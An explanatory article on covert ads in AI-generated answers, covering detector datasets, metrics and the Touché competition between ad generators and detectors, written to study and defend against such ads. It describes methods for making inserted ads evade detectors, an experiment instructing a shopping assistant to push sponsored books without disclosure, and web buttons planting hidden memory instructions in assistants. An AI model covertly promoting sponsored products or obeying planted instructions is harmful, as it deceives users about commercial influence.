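# Covert advertising in AI-generated text: can detectors keep pace with stealthier ads?

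## What a covert ad in an AI answer is, and how a detector is scored

A covert ad in an AI answer is a promotion that a chatbot presents as ordinary advice, without disclosing that someone stands to gain from it. Chatbots run on large language models, which can fit an ad to almost any question. Since 2024, researchers have been building programs to detect these ads, while others, sometimes the same people, have been building systems whose ads the detectors miss. We don't yet know whether detectors can remain useful as the ads get subtler.

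Hidden advertising is much older than chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, uses the term native advertising for ads that resemble the news, reviews or entertainment around them. One example in its guide for businesses is a magazine article called "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen". A cabinet maker pays for it, most of the pictures show the company's products, and the layout matches the magazine's other articles. Readers would take it for the magazine's own opinion, so it needs a clear disclosure. The FTC considers an ad deceptive if its format misleads people about its commercial nature, even when every claim about the product is true. When it announced the guide in December 2015, the FTC (2015) explained that people who know something is an ad weigh it differently or may not read it at all. A video game doesn't need a disclosure if a company pays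 for characters to wear its sunglasses, because players are unlikely to care whether the sunglasses were paid for or chosen by the designer. A chatbot's answer to someone asking what to buy is much closer to the kitchen article.

A generated native ad is a promotion that a language model blends into an otherwise ordinary answer. The advertiser supplies a product and a few of its selling points, and the ad generator, the system that puts the ad into the answer, words it to suit the question. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) studies ads of this kind.

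### One answer, with and without an ad

Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, the web page of a research competition on detecting such ads, gives a typical example. The query is "Can you recommend a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker?" The organic response, meaning the one without paid influence, comes from the search engine Brave. It lists a compact model from OXO, a Mason-jar brewer from County Line Kitchen and a Braun machine that is actually a drip coffee maker, and ends with a line about finding one that suits the user's needs.

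The version with the ad is the same up to that point, then adds three sentences. The first is a question about whether the user would also like cold brew on the go. The second introduces the Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co., which holds 750 ml and comes in "a stylish blue color". The third describes the bottle as perfect for taking tea or coffee along and repeats the company's name. The answer has no ad label, but the dataset counts all three sentences as the ad, including the opening question, which names no product.

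The ad is a simulation that a language model was prompted to insert into a real answer for the dataset. The organic part also names brands and praises them (the Mason-jar brewer suits a rustic kitchen, the OXO is a great choice for small spaces), so a detector that reacted only to brand names and praise would flag the answer with or without the ad.

The Bird & Blend ad is fairly easy to spot because it changes the subject and uses sales language. Heineking and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree. An overt ad draws attention with glowing words or by taking up much of the text, while a covert one may only mention the product among several options. A covert version of the coffee ad might list the bottle as a fourth bullet point, with its capacity and no introduction. Neither version discloses a payment, but the covert one also hides that it is promoting anything.

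Whether a passage is an ad depends partly on whether someone paid for it, and the text doesn't contain that information. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies posts by people on the Chinese social platform RedNote, counts a post as a covert ad if its author intends to promote a product for direct payment from the brand and deliberately makes the post look like regular content. The annotators had no payment records, so they relied on clues such as purchase links, exaggerated praise or a focus on a single brand. Honest posts more often compared rival brands or mentioned a product's shortcomings. These clues probably help less with chatbots, whose organic answers to shopping questions routinely compare brands and say something positive about each.

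### How commercial influence gets into an answer

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by comparison with what the model would have done anyway:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the context (such as the question) and π the intervention, for instance an instruction to favour x. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x when someone intervenes, and the second is the same probability when nobody does. If an assistant would recommend the Bird & Blend bottle in 2 of every 100 answers without a payment and in 60 of every 100 with one, the influence is 58 percentage points. A detector that sees only one answer can't measure either probability, so it has to infer the intervention from the wording.

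Many of these answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents before it writes. It turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for documents with similar numbers, sometimes reorders them, and copies the best ones into the model's prompt next to the question. The model then answers from those documents, and researchers call such an answer grounded. Different parties can influence the answer through the choice of documents, their content, the instructions in the prompt, or a rewrite of the finished answer.

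The company that provides the chatbot can place covert ads in its answers. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, imagine a service in which advertisers choose the queries, the product and the qualities to stress, and the provider's language model writes the ad into the response. Advertisers never write prompts, which protects the provider from malicious ones. By contrast, the ads now in ChatGPT, available in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* of October 2026, are labelled units below the response. A provider could also sell influence at the retrieval step, by letting an advertiser's bid raise a document's score and make it more likely to reach the prompt. The answer would then contain no added passage, and Qiu and Mei point out that it would still read as organic.

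A business that runs its own chatbot on another company's model can also insert covert ads, because it writes the chatbot's standing instructions, which customers do not see. According to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), OpenAI and Google did not forbid the use of their models for personalized advertising, and encouraged commercial products built on them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with a shopping assistant for books. The experimenters told the model to steer people towards sponsored books, never disclose the sponsorship, and keep product descriptions similar in length so that none would look suspicious.

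Outsiders can also plant the influence in material that the model will read. *SafeGEO* (2026) describes generative engine optimization, the successor to search-engine optimization, in which website owners rewrite their pages so that AI systems will cite or recommend them. Microsoft (2026) found real businesses with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one asked the user's assistant for a summary, but also gave it a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Similarly, when an AI agent calls a shopping tool, the results are added to its context, and the tool's operator can include a paid product among them. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if the operator honestly labels the product "sponsored", the label is just more text in the context, and whether it reaches the user depends on the model.

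Planted ads are hard to tell from ordinary marketing copy. Schmidt and colleagues note that when a chatbot draws on a company's own web page, the answer sometimes adopts the page's promotional tone, even though nobody paid for placement. Flagging such a sentence may be right for a user who wants less advertising, but it is an error in a test where only inserted ads count.

The remedy also depends on the source of the influence. Qiu and Mei suggest disclosure rules for paid ads, antitrust enforcement where a platform favours its own products, and better security against outsiders, though all three kinds of influence can produce much the same answer.

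### Who would run a detector

Schmidt and colleagues were thinking of an ad blocker for the user. Ordinary ad blockers stop the browser from loading ad scripts or contacting ad servers, but they can't block a generated native ad because it arrives in the same text as the answer. A new kind of blocker would have to read the answer, find the ad, and highlight it or cut it out. The Touché competition has separate tasks for deciding whether a response contains an ad, marking where it is, and rewriting the response without it. Such a blocker would ideally run on the user's phone or laptop, which favours small models, and it may have little information beyond the text. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025), an entry in an earlier round, treats detection as a yes-or-no judgement from the response alone.

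A regulator wants to know whether someone has broken a disclosure rule. In the US, the FTC looks at the net impression an ad makes on a reasonable consumer. In the EU, as Pouryousef and colleagues summarize it, the Digital Services Act requires every ad to be recognizable as an ad, to name the party behind it and to explain why this particular user is seeing it. A detector can give a regulator a list of answers worth investigating, but evidence of payment has to come from elsewhere, such as contracts or company records.

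Auditors, such as academics or consumer groups, can ask an assistant thousands of questions, and repeat the same question many times, to estimate how often ads appear. They care less about any single answer. They usually cannot inspect the ranking scores that would reveal a paid preference at the retrieval step.

The provider has the most information because it can see the prompts, the retrieved documents and the assistant's memory. It needs a detector only for influence that outsiders plant, not for ads it inserts itself, and it can look for that influence before the model writes anything. Microsoft, for example, filters incoming prompts for known patterns of manipulation. Social media moderators, for whom Zheng and colleagues made their data, are in a similar position.

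### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that a detector reads 100 responses, of which 20 contain an ad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response with an ad | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Organic response | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Researchers compute these measures from the four inner cells:

- Recall is the share of responses with ads that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
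- The false-negative rate is the share of responses with ads that it misses: 4 of 20, or 20%. It always equals 1 minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of organic responses that it wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that do contain an ad: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

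A stealthier ad generator raises the false-negative rate because the detector misses more ads. Suppose the generator changes its wording and the detector now catches only 10 of the 20 ads. The false-negative rate rises from 20% to 50%, and recall drops from 80% to 50%. The false-positive rate stays at 10% because the organic responses haven't changed. Precision still falls, to 10 of 18 flagged responses, or 56%, and F1 falls to 0.53.

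Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all responses that contain an ad. In the table it is 20%. If it were 2%, 20 of every 1,000 responses would contain ads. The original detector would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 organic responses. Its precision would be 14%, although it would be no worse at telling the two kinds of response apart.

Most detectors produce a score, and their developers choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more ads but also causes more false alarms, so recall means little without the false-positive rate or precision. Detectors also differ in the unit of text they score. A sentence classifier judges sentences or pairs of sentences, and would look for a break like the one between the coffee makers and the question about cold brew on the go. A token classifier labels each word or word piece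 as part of an ad or not.

### What keeping pace would mean

A detector learns patterns from examples of ads. If many of those ads open with "for those who", the detector learns to react to that phrase. When the ad generator's developer bans the phrase or switches to another model, the detector misses more ads, and its developer retrains it on new examples. Heineking and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game. In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) developed an ad rewriter and a detector against each other.

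Heineking and colleagues consider a detector robust if it copes with new kinds of ads without retraining. To test this, they keep the question, the original response and the product the same, change the ad's style or the model that writes it, and check whether the detector finds significantly fewer ads. Keeping pace is a looser standard in that it allows retraining, but the detector has to recover after every change by the generator. Its false-negative rate would have to return to about its old level before the next change, without a higher false-positive rate. If the detector in the example got from 50% misses back to 20% by flagging 40% of organic responses, it would not have kept pace.

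A generator can escape any detector by making its ads too faint to sway anyone, which is hardly a failure of the detector. A fair test would therefore measure the ads' effect on readers as well as the miss rate.

Retraining also requires new examples known to be ads. Researchers can make their own, as in the coffee example, but real covert ads come without labels, and Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of them.

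## How well detectors find the kind of ads they were trained on

Researchers trained the first detectors on simulated ads. On new ads made the same way, the best detector now misses fewer than 1 in 100 and rarely flags a response that has no ad. Much of that success comes from how the researchers made the ads.

### The first data set

Schmidt and colleagues built the data set Webis Generated Native Ads 2024 around the advertising service they had imagined. They chose ten commercial topics, such as banking, cars and streaming, and for each took up to 500 of the search queries that advertisers compete for most. They sent each of the 4,868 queries twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, two chatbots that search the web before they answer. They kept only English answers of four to twelve sentences, which left 11,303 organic responses.

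They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to suggest products and qualities to praise, and checked and extended its suggestions until they had 100 products per topic. GPT-4 shortlisted two to five products for each query, and the researchers picked two of them. Finally, they prompted GPT-4 to work the product and its qualities into the answer. The model sometimes changed other parts of the answer too, so they kept only versions in which the ad affected a single sentence. That left 6,041 responses with ads, and the data set records the exact position of each ad.

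Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, the web page of the competition's first round, shows one of these ads. The answer to the query "union bank online account" explains how to open an account and lists the types on offer. The ad follows in a sentence that begins "While you're exploring your financial options" and praises the rates of Union Bank Home Loans. The next sentence returns to the requirements of each account without mentioning the loans.

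### How the detectors work

A sentence-pair classifier looks for interruptions of this kind. Schmidt and colleagues started from MiniLM and MPNet, two small models that turn text into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. They fine-tuned both, which means that they continued the models' training on examples of the task:

1. Take a sentence with an ad and one of its immediate neighbours, and label the pair as positive.
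2. Take the matching pair from the original answer, without the ad, and label it as negative. Add further negative pairs from elsewhere in the original answers.
3. Feed each pair to the model, convert the embedding into a score between 0 and 1, and compare the score with the label.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error, and repeat.

Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh (2025), in *Pirate Passau at Touché*, write out the conversion for detectors built on the same two models:

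p = σ(w·e + b)

Here e is the embedding, with 384 numbers for MiniLM and 768 for MPNet. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In their version, a response counts as an ad if p is above 0.5.

The sentence-pair classifier thus learns to predict whether one sentence follows another as it would in an ad-free answer. In the Union Bank example, the step from account types to home loans should get a high score, and the step from account types to account requirements a low one. The classifier reads only two sentences at a time, so it can't use clues from elsewhere in the answer.

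A token classifier reads the whole response at once, so it can connect a flattering adjective with a product name several words away. It labels each token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Heineking and colleagues borrowed the labels from programs that find the names of people and places in text. B marks the first token of a name, I marks the other tokens in it, and O marks everything outside. The researchers label the advertised item, the advertiser and the rest of the ad separately. In the coffee answer, everything about the OXO and the Mason-jar brewer would get O. "Cold" in "Cold Brew Tea Bottle" would get B-ITEM and the other three words I-ITEM, while "Bird" in "Bird & Blend Tea Co." would get B-ADVERTISER.

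Simpler detectors use the words in a sentence but ignore their order. Heineking and colleagues' random forest checks which words from a selected vocabulary occur in each sentence. They selected the words by mutual information, which measures how much a word's presence reveals about whether the sentence belongs to an ad. The forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Each tree classifies a sentence through a series of yes-or-no checks on these words, and the majority vote decides the result. Heineking and colleagues' support-vector machine (SVM) represents each word as a ready-made list of 300 numbers, averages these lists over the sentence, and uses the boundary that best separates ad sentences from the rest.

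Both models flag a response if they flag any sentence in it, so each additional sentence raises the chance of a false alarm. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of organic sentences would wrongly flag about 40% of ten-sentence organic responses.

Prompting a large language model takes no training on labelled ads. Schmidt and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the smaller Mistral 7B a query and a response, and asked the models to list any products, brands and passages they identified as advertising. A third model, Alpaca 7B, had trouble with the full prompt, so the researchers asked it only for products and brands. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh put four labelled examples into their prompt and asked for a 1 or a 0. In another version, their program searched the training data for similar responses and used two with ads and two without as the examples.

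### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Schmidt and colleagues tested the detectors on a mixture of all ten topics:

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MiniLM | Fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca 7B | Prompted | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompted | 0.42 | 0.49 |

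About 35% of the responses in the data set contain an ad, so a program that flagged every response would have a precision of about 0.35. Alpaca's precision was barely higher. Taking a majority vote of the three prompted models raised recall to 0.90, but precision was only 0.41.

GPT-4's precision is low partly because only inserted ads count as correct, a rule it was not given. For the query "t shirts for women", for example, the prompted models labeled an organic list of shirts as advertising. Schmidt and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 of GPT-4's false positives without telling them which texts these were, and most of the annotators saw an ad in 26 of them. If the same share held for all its false positives, GPT-4's precision by human standards would be about 0.75.

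The annotators also read 50 ads that GPT-4 had missed and found 47 of them, so these ads were not especially hard to spot for people who were looking for advertising.

Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh got a similar ranking with newer models on the competition's development data. Their fine-tuned MiniLM reached an F1 of 0.97, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with four examples in the prompt, reached 0.53 and 0.45. (These scores appear to be averages over responses with and without ads, so they aren't strictly comparable with F1 scores for ads alone.) Choosing similar examples for the prompt raised the score to 0.62. MiniLM has 23 million parameters and the two prompted models have at least 70 billion each, so for this task, training on a few thousand labelled ads helped more than using a much larger model. But all of the prompted models are old by now, and a current one might do much better.

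One of their comparisons helps explain what the detectors pick up. A random forest using weighted word counts scored 0.85, but with MiniLM embeddings instead, without fine-tuning, the score fell to 0.61. Word counts keep an ad's telltale words, while an embedding summarizes the whole response. One sentence about a tea bottle probably does little to change the summary of a long answer about coffee makers.

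### More queries, more models, real products

The researchers' second data set is less uniform. *Webis Generated Native Ads 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training material for ad blockers. According to *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025), the team collected keywords from 16 commercial topics and from Google's trending searches, then had GPT-4o-mini turn them into ordinary questions and write some more. The team put the resulting 9,062 questions to four search engines that write answers: Brave, Copilot, Perplexity and You.com.

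This time the products came from real advertisers. The team entered the keywords into the search engine Startpage and scraped the sponsored results, collecting 11,613 products and services along with the advertisers' claims about them. They then had several models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family insert the ads, using five prompts that specified the ad's position and form, such as a follow-up question or a call to action. The public data contain 30,731 responses without ads and 13,996 with them. The competition's organizers held back another set for scoring entries.

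Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on the training portion and tested them on 4,316 organic responses and 1,904 with ads. Precision and recall together imply the approximate false-positive rates in the last column:

| Detector | Unit it judges | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Token | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| BERT | Token | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.6% |
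| ModernBERT | Sentence pair | 0.964 | 0.977 | 1.6% |
| MiniLM | Sentence pair | 0.976 | 0.938 | 1.0% |
| MPNet | Sentence pair | 0.992 | 0.926 | 0.3% |
| Random forest | Sentence | 0.883 | 0.914 | 5.3% |
| SVM | Sentence | 0.470 | 0.812 | 40% |

The ModernBERT token classifier missed only 3 of the 1,904 ads. The random forest did fairly well for a model that ignores word order, and it could run on devices too weak to run the others.

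Finding the exact words of an ad is harder than detecting that there is one. Heineking and colleagues counted a product name, an advertiser or another stretch of advertising as found only if the token classifier labelled every token in it correctly. By that standard, ModernBERT's F1 was 0.80 and BERT's was 0.73. A blocker that highlights ads still works if the boundaries are slightly wrong, but one that deletes them might leave half a slogan behind or remove useful advice.

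### Why the scores are so high

In both data sets, the search engine wrote a complete answer and a second model then inserted an ad without rewriting the rest. In the 2024 data, this is partly because the researchers discarded every version in which GPT-4 had changed more than one sentence. That test therefore includes no ads that spread their claims across several paragraphs, which might be the hardest kind for a sentence-pair classifier to detect.

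Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the 2024 data, using DeBERTa, another small language model. It correctly classified about 98% of responses it had not seen, whereas always answering "no ad" would be right about 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the insertion method leaves patterns that are easy to detect, and made harder training examples.

Readers can spot some of these patterns themselves. When GPT-4 found no natural link between the product and the answer, it often opened the ad with "for those who" (399 cases) or "alternatively" (54 cases). Those phrases account for at most 7.5% of the 2024 ads, so the detectors must have learned other cues as well. Schmidt and colleagues found that the ads share little vocabulary, even within a topic, but they removed very common words before comparing, which probably included every word in "for those who".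 In the 2025 data, the question about cold brew on the go seems to come from a prompt that asked for a follow-up question.

Praise alone is a poor cue for detecting ads. Heineking and colleagues flagged responses using a published dictionary's lists of positive and overstated words, and did worse than random guessing. Using the 200 words most closely associated with ads in the training data worked better, but not as well as any of the seven trained detectors.

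The detectors may also be reacting to a change of author. In the 2024 data, Copilot or YouChat wrote the answer and GPT-4 wrote the ad. A detector could score well by noticing that one sentence differs in style from those around it, whether or not it promotes anything. To rule this out, researchers would need responses where the model that wrote the ads had instead inserted a neutral sentence, such as a fact about brewing temperature. The organic responses in these two tests are unedited.

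The detectors can also find ads for products they weren't trained on. Schmidt and colleagues kept all ads for the same item in the same part of the data, so no test product appeared in training. They also trained each small model on nine topics and tested it on the tenth. Recall stayed at or above 0.93 for MPNet and 0.89 for MiniLM. Precision dropped more, to 0.84 for MPNet and 0.73 for MiniLM on vacations. One false alarm was an organic answer about JetBlue Vacations that praised its "seamless planning process", probably in words close to the company's own.

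Almost all the ads that the small models missed in these tests were closely related to the query. For example, they missed an ad for PNC Virtual Wallet in a response to "pnc online", a search for the bank PNC's website. These misses are worrying because marketing research cited by Schmidt and colleagues finds that ads in text work better when they fit the surrounding content. A detector with this weakness can still have a high average score if most of the test ads fit their answers less well.

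Testing on familiar ads is still useful for ruling out weak detectors. The SVM's 40% false-positive rate is too high for a blocker, however well it might handle new styles. But a good score doesn't carry over directly to ordinary use, partly because 31% of the responses in the 2025 test contain ads. If only 2% did, and the error rates stayed the same, the precision of the ModernBERT token classifier would fall from 99.5% to about 90%, MiniLM's from 98% to 65%, and the random forest's from 88% to 26%.

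These tests also don't include any ad that a company paid a chatbot provider to insert. In Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), researchers who train such detectors say their models find inserted product ads well, but they have only been able to test them on artificial data. Real advertisers could use other models and instructions, and detectors often do poorly even on a new set of simulated ads. Kiesel and colleagues report that most of the detectors that teams in the competition had trained on the 2024 ads either missed more than half of the 2025 ads or flagged many organic responses.

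## A public competition between ad generators and detectors

Touché is a yearly series of research competitions on argument and persuasion. In 2025 it added a task on ads in AI answers, with one part for ad generators and another for detectors. Four teams (JU-NLP, Git Gud, TeamCMU and Pirate Passau) submitted a total of 12 detectors and five generators. Pirate Passau entered only detectors. The best generator got 28% of its ads past the organizers' detector, and the teams' best detector found 76% of the ads in a new test set. Both figures depend heavily on which ads the detectors were trained on.

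### Writing an answer with an ad in it

For the generation part, Kiesel and colleagues gave the teams 100 questions. Each question came with 20 to 100 passages from web pages, found by a keyword search. It also came with up to four products or services to advertise, each with a list of qualities to praise. The teams had to base their answers on the passages and write a separate answer for each product or service. The ad had to be hard to detect and fit seamlessly into the rest of the answer. According to Touché's slides, each generator produced 367 responses, some of them without an ad.

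One of the questions is whether chocolate-covered strawberries are a popular dessert for special occasions, and the advertised product comes from a company called Choc on Choc. The first sentence of the organizers' sample answer confirms that the strawberries are popular and includes a seven-word ad, calling them "a gourmet treat from Choc on Choc." Touché's task page has a more conventional example about virtual-reality workouts. The answer describes exercise games mentioned in the passages, then recommends the Meta Quest 3 headset in a final sentence.

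The organizers let teams see the test questions in advance so that they could use language models over the internet and submit finished answers (Heineking, 2025, *Test Datasets*). But all the teams used small open models from the Mistral and Qwen families, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the competition doesn't show what the strongest models of 2025 could have done.

To score the generators, the organizers trained a detector based on ModernBERT on their new 2025 ads, which the teams didn't have. On other ads from the same collection, its precision was 95.3% and its recall 97.9%. A generator's score was this detector's false-negative rate on its ads:

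| Generator | Ads missed | Organic responses flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, version 2 | 27.9% | 0% |
| JU-NLP, version 1 | 17.0% | 1% |
| TeamCMU | 14.2% | 50% |
| Git Gud, Qwen2.5 | 9.0% | 10% |
| Git Gud, Qwen3 | 8.2% | 4% |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.4% | 68% |

The organizers published the middle column. The last column is calculated from their precision figures, assuming each generator was asked for 267 responses with an ad and 100 without. This split fits all the published scores.

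The baseline generator was deliberately crude. It copied the web passage that best matched the question and, if there was a product to advertise, added a sentence beginning "For those interested in". The detector missed only about one of these ads. But it also flagged about two-thirds of the passages copied without an added ad, probably because many of the web pages were already promotional. It might therefore have flagged many of the responses with ads even without the added sentence.

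The same problem affects TeamCMU's result. The detector flagged 86% of its responses with ads, but also half of those without, so a flag is weak evidence that a TeamCMU response contains an ad. JU-NLP's result is easier to interpret because the detector flagged none of the organic responses from version 2, though it missed 28% of that version's ads. A lower threshold might have caught more of them without raising many false alarms, since there were none, but the organizers reported only one setting.

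JU-NLP trained its model on pairs of responses that another copy of the same model had ranked by fluency and by how hard the ad was to notice. Git Gud first wrote an answer without ads, then produced up to three versions with an added ad sentence and chose one that read naturally and stayed close to the original. If its own detector found the ad, the generator tried again. TeamCMU used its own detector to choose among several rewrites.

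### What the organizers saw in the answers

Kiesel and colleagues read up to 100 responses per entry, mostly ones their detector had misclassified. Almost all were valid and relevant to the question. Nine of Git Gud's responses contained leftover notes from the model's reasoning, for example about where to put the ad. Both versions of JU-NLP's model failed to answer a question about West USA Realty.

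Some of the missed ads failed to promote the product. In 20 responses, the generator attributed the product's qualities to something else. This happened only with generic products such as "health insurance plan", which have no brand name to praise. An advertiser would be unlikely to pay for such an ad, but it counted in the generator's favour because the detector missed it.

In another 20 responses, the advertised product was nearly identical to the subject of the question. One user asked about playing online games on a PS4, and the ad was for the PlayStation 4 console. Another asked whether United Healthcare had a mobile app, and the ad was for UnitedHealthcare. A response without an ad would name the same product, so a detector has little evidence of an ad apart from the praise. The small detectors in the 2024 tests had the same weakness. The published rates imply that the organizers read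 about 165 missed ads, so each of these two causes accounts for roughly one in eight.

The detector also missed ads that spread the product's qualities throughout the response and ads that began with a linking phrase such as "additionally" or "for example". These are ordinary features of good writing, and a generator could produce them without using any information about the detector.

In 26 organic responses, the detector mistook bold text or headings for advertising. TeamCMU submitted 21 of these, which partly explains that team's low precision. Another 13 responses that triggered false alarms used the verb "consider", and eight had very positive vocabulary. "Consider" also appears in the baseline's ad sentence, but people often use it when giving unpaid advice.

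The reading was a check on the scores and didn't change them. The organizers didn't measure whether readers noticed the ads or found them persuasive.

### Does grounding hide an ad?

A model that writes the ad and the answer together could fit the ad to the retrieved material, so a detector that looks for abrupt changes of subject or style might miss it. Such changes are more likely when a second model adds the ad to a finished answer.

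The competition gives only weak support for this idea. Git Gud and TeamCMU both wrote an ad-free answer from the passages and added the ad afterwards. JU-NLP trained a single model to write the responses, apparently with the ad included, and the detector missed more of its ads. But JU-NLP also used a different language model and trained it to make ads hard to notice. Its two versions differ by 11 percentage points, while version 1 is only 3 points ahead of TeamCMU, so details of the training may matter more than when the ad is added.

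No entry isolates the effect of grounding, and since all the generators worked from retrieved passages, there is no ungrounded entry to compare them with. A proper test would give one model the same passages, product and qualities in two conditions, where it would either write the answer and the ad together or write the answer first and then insert the ad. The same detector would judge both sets, along with ad-free answers to check that any drop in recall didn't come from a general change in how often it flags text.

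The competition suggests that grounding responses in retrieved passages can cause false alarms. The baseline's ad-free responses were the retrieved passages themselves, and the detector flagged about 68% of them. Among the generators that paraphrased the passages, Git Gud and JU-NLP had rates of 10% or lower, but TeamCMU, which used headings and bold text, had a higher rate. An assistant that quotes company web pages closely could therefore set off a detector even if nobody had paid to influence the answer.

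### Detecting ads from a new collection

In the detection part, the teams' programs had to judge 6,748 responses, of which 2,055 contained an ad. They could use the question, its general topic and the name of the search engine as well as the response. These are the eight highest-scoring detectors. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
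|---|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, DeBERTa | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 8.9% |
| Git Gud, DeBERTa (version 2) | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 | 0.4% |
| TeamCMU, DeBERTa | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 | 1.2% |
| Git Gud, RoBERTa | 0.985 | 0.460 | 0.627 | 0.3% |
| Organizers' baseline, MiniLM | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 | 7.9% |
| Pirate Passau, MPNet | 0.399 | 0.917 | 0.556 | 60% |
| Pirate Passau, word counts | 0.395 | 0.734 | 0.514 | 49% |
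| JU-NLP, MPNet (version 2) | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.511 | 0.4% |

A program that flagged every response would get an F1 of 0.467, and five of the teams' 12 entries did no better. One of them, JU-NLP's other MPNet model, flagged practically everything. Pirate Passau's entry based on the large model Llama 3.1 flagged only two of the 6,748 responses, one of them correctly. The team's fine-tuned MiniLM had scored 0.97 on the development data but got only 0.41 here, and found 29% of the ads.

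The new ads were not especially hard to detect. On these same 6,748 responses, the organizers' ModernBERT detector reached a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 97.9%. It had the advantage of training on other ads from the 2025 collection, while the teams had received the 2024 collection to develop their detectors. Training data also made a large difference for MiniLM. The organizers' baseline, a MiniLM trained on the 2024 ads, found 48% of the new ones. When Heineking and colleagues trained MiniLM on 2025 ads, it found 94% in a separate test on the same collection.

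For the new ads, the organizers used full questions instead of the 2024 collection's keywords, took the products from real search ads, and had six language models insert them instead of one. They also made sure that no ad appeared in both the training and test portions. Because they changed so much at once, the results don't show which change hurt detection most. A detector might handle new products well but not a new model's phrasing, or the reverse.

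The three entries behind the winner seldom flagged an organic response but missed more than half the ads. They had probably learned some features of the 2024 ads that still reliably indicate advertising but that most of the new ads lack. A user who knew only that 98% of a detector's warnings were correct might well trust it, without knowing how many ads it missed.

Which detector is best depends on how common ads are. About 30% of the test responses contained an ad, and at that rate JU-NLP's higher recall outweighed its false alarms. If only 2% of responses contained an ad and the error rates stayed the same, about 15% of JU-NLP's warnings would be correct, compared with 73% for Git Gud's DeBERTa. Git Gud's detector would therefore suit an ad blocker better, even though it finds fewer ads. An auditor with time to check every flagged response might still prefer JU-NLP's.

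JU-NLP's winning detector used both the question and the response, while Git Gud's detectors used only the response. The question could help because a product unrelated to it stands out. JU-NLP's other two entries used only the response and did much worse, but they also used a different underlying model, so the lack of the question may not be why they did worse.

### The teams' detectors against the teams' ads

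The organizers then ran all the detectors on the responses from the five competing generators. Their own ModernBERT detector found 85% of these ads on average, while the baseline MiniLM, which was trained only on the 2024 ads, found 23%. The ads were the same, so a generator's evasion score depends as much on the detector as on the generator. JU-NLP scored 28% against a detector with fairly recent training data, and an older detector might miss far more of its ads.

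JU-NLP's DeBERTa found 74% of the ads by other teams and 67% of those by its own team. Pirate Passau's MPNet found 90%, more than the organizers' detector, but its precision was only 0.83. That is not much better than the precision of about 0.73 it would get by flagging every response, since about 73% of these responses contained an ad.

Git Gud's generator was supposed to replace any response in which the team's own detector found the ad. Yet the team's two best detectors found 50% and 63% of the ads from its own generators, compared with 22% and 19% of those from other teams. The organizers don't explain why Git Gud's detectors still found so many of its own ads.

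### Locating and removing ads

For 2026, the organizers dropped ad generation and kept the three jobs of an ad blocker: detecting, marking and removing ads. Teams could enter any of the three, according to Touché's task page.

The teams could now train their detectors on the public part of the 2025 collection, and the organizers tested them on an unpublished part in the same format. Scores from this edition will therefore mainly show how well detectors find familiar kinds of ads. The 2025 edition was harder in this respect.

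The score for marking an ad's position depends on how much the marked characters overlap with the real ad. A detector that gets the start slightly wrong still earns most of the credit, whereas Heineking and colleagues used an all-or-nothing count for their token classifiers.

Touché's programme for September 2026 included papers on the ad task from two teams. The team from ZHAW, a Swiss university, worked on detection using "Query-Aware Transformers and Neutral Reference Embeddings", according to its paper's title. "Query-aware" suggests a model that reads the question along with the response, as JU-NLP's winning detector did. The neutral reference is presumably an ad-free text to compare with the response. That comparison would be closer to Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence, which depends on what the assistant would have recommended anyway. But a detector outside the assistant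 would have to estimate that ad-free answer, and an unusual recommendation isn't necessarily a paid one. The Code-Doctors paper covers ad removal and a separate Touché task on recognizing arguments.

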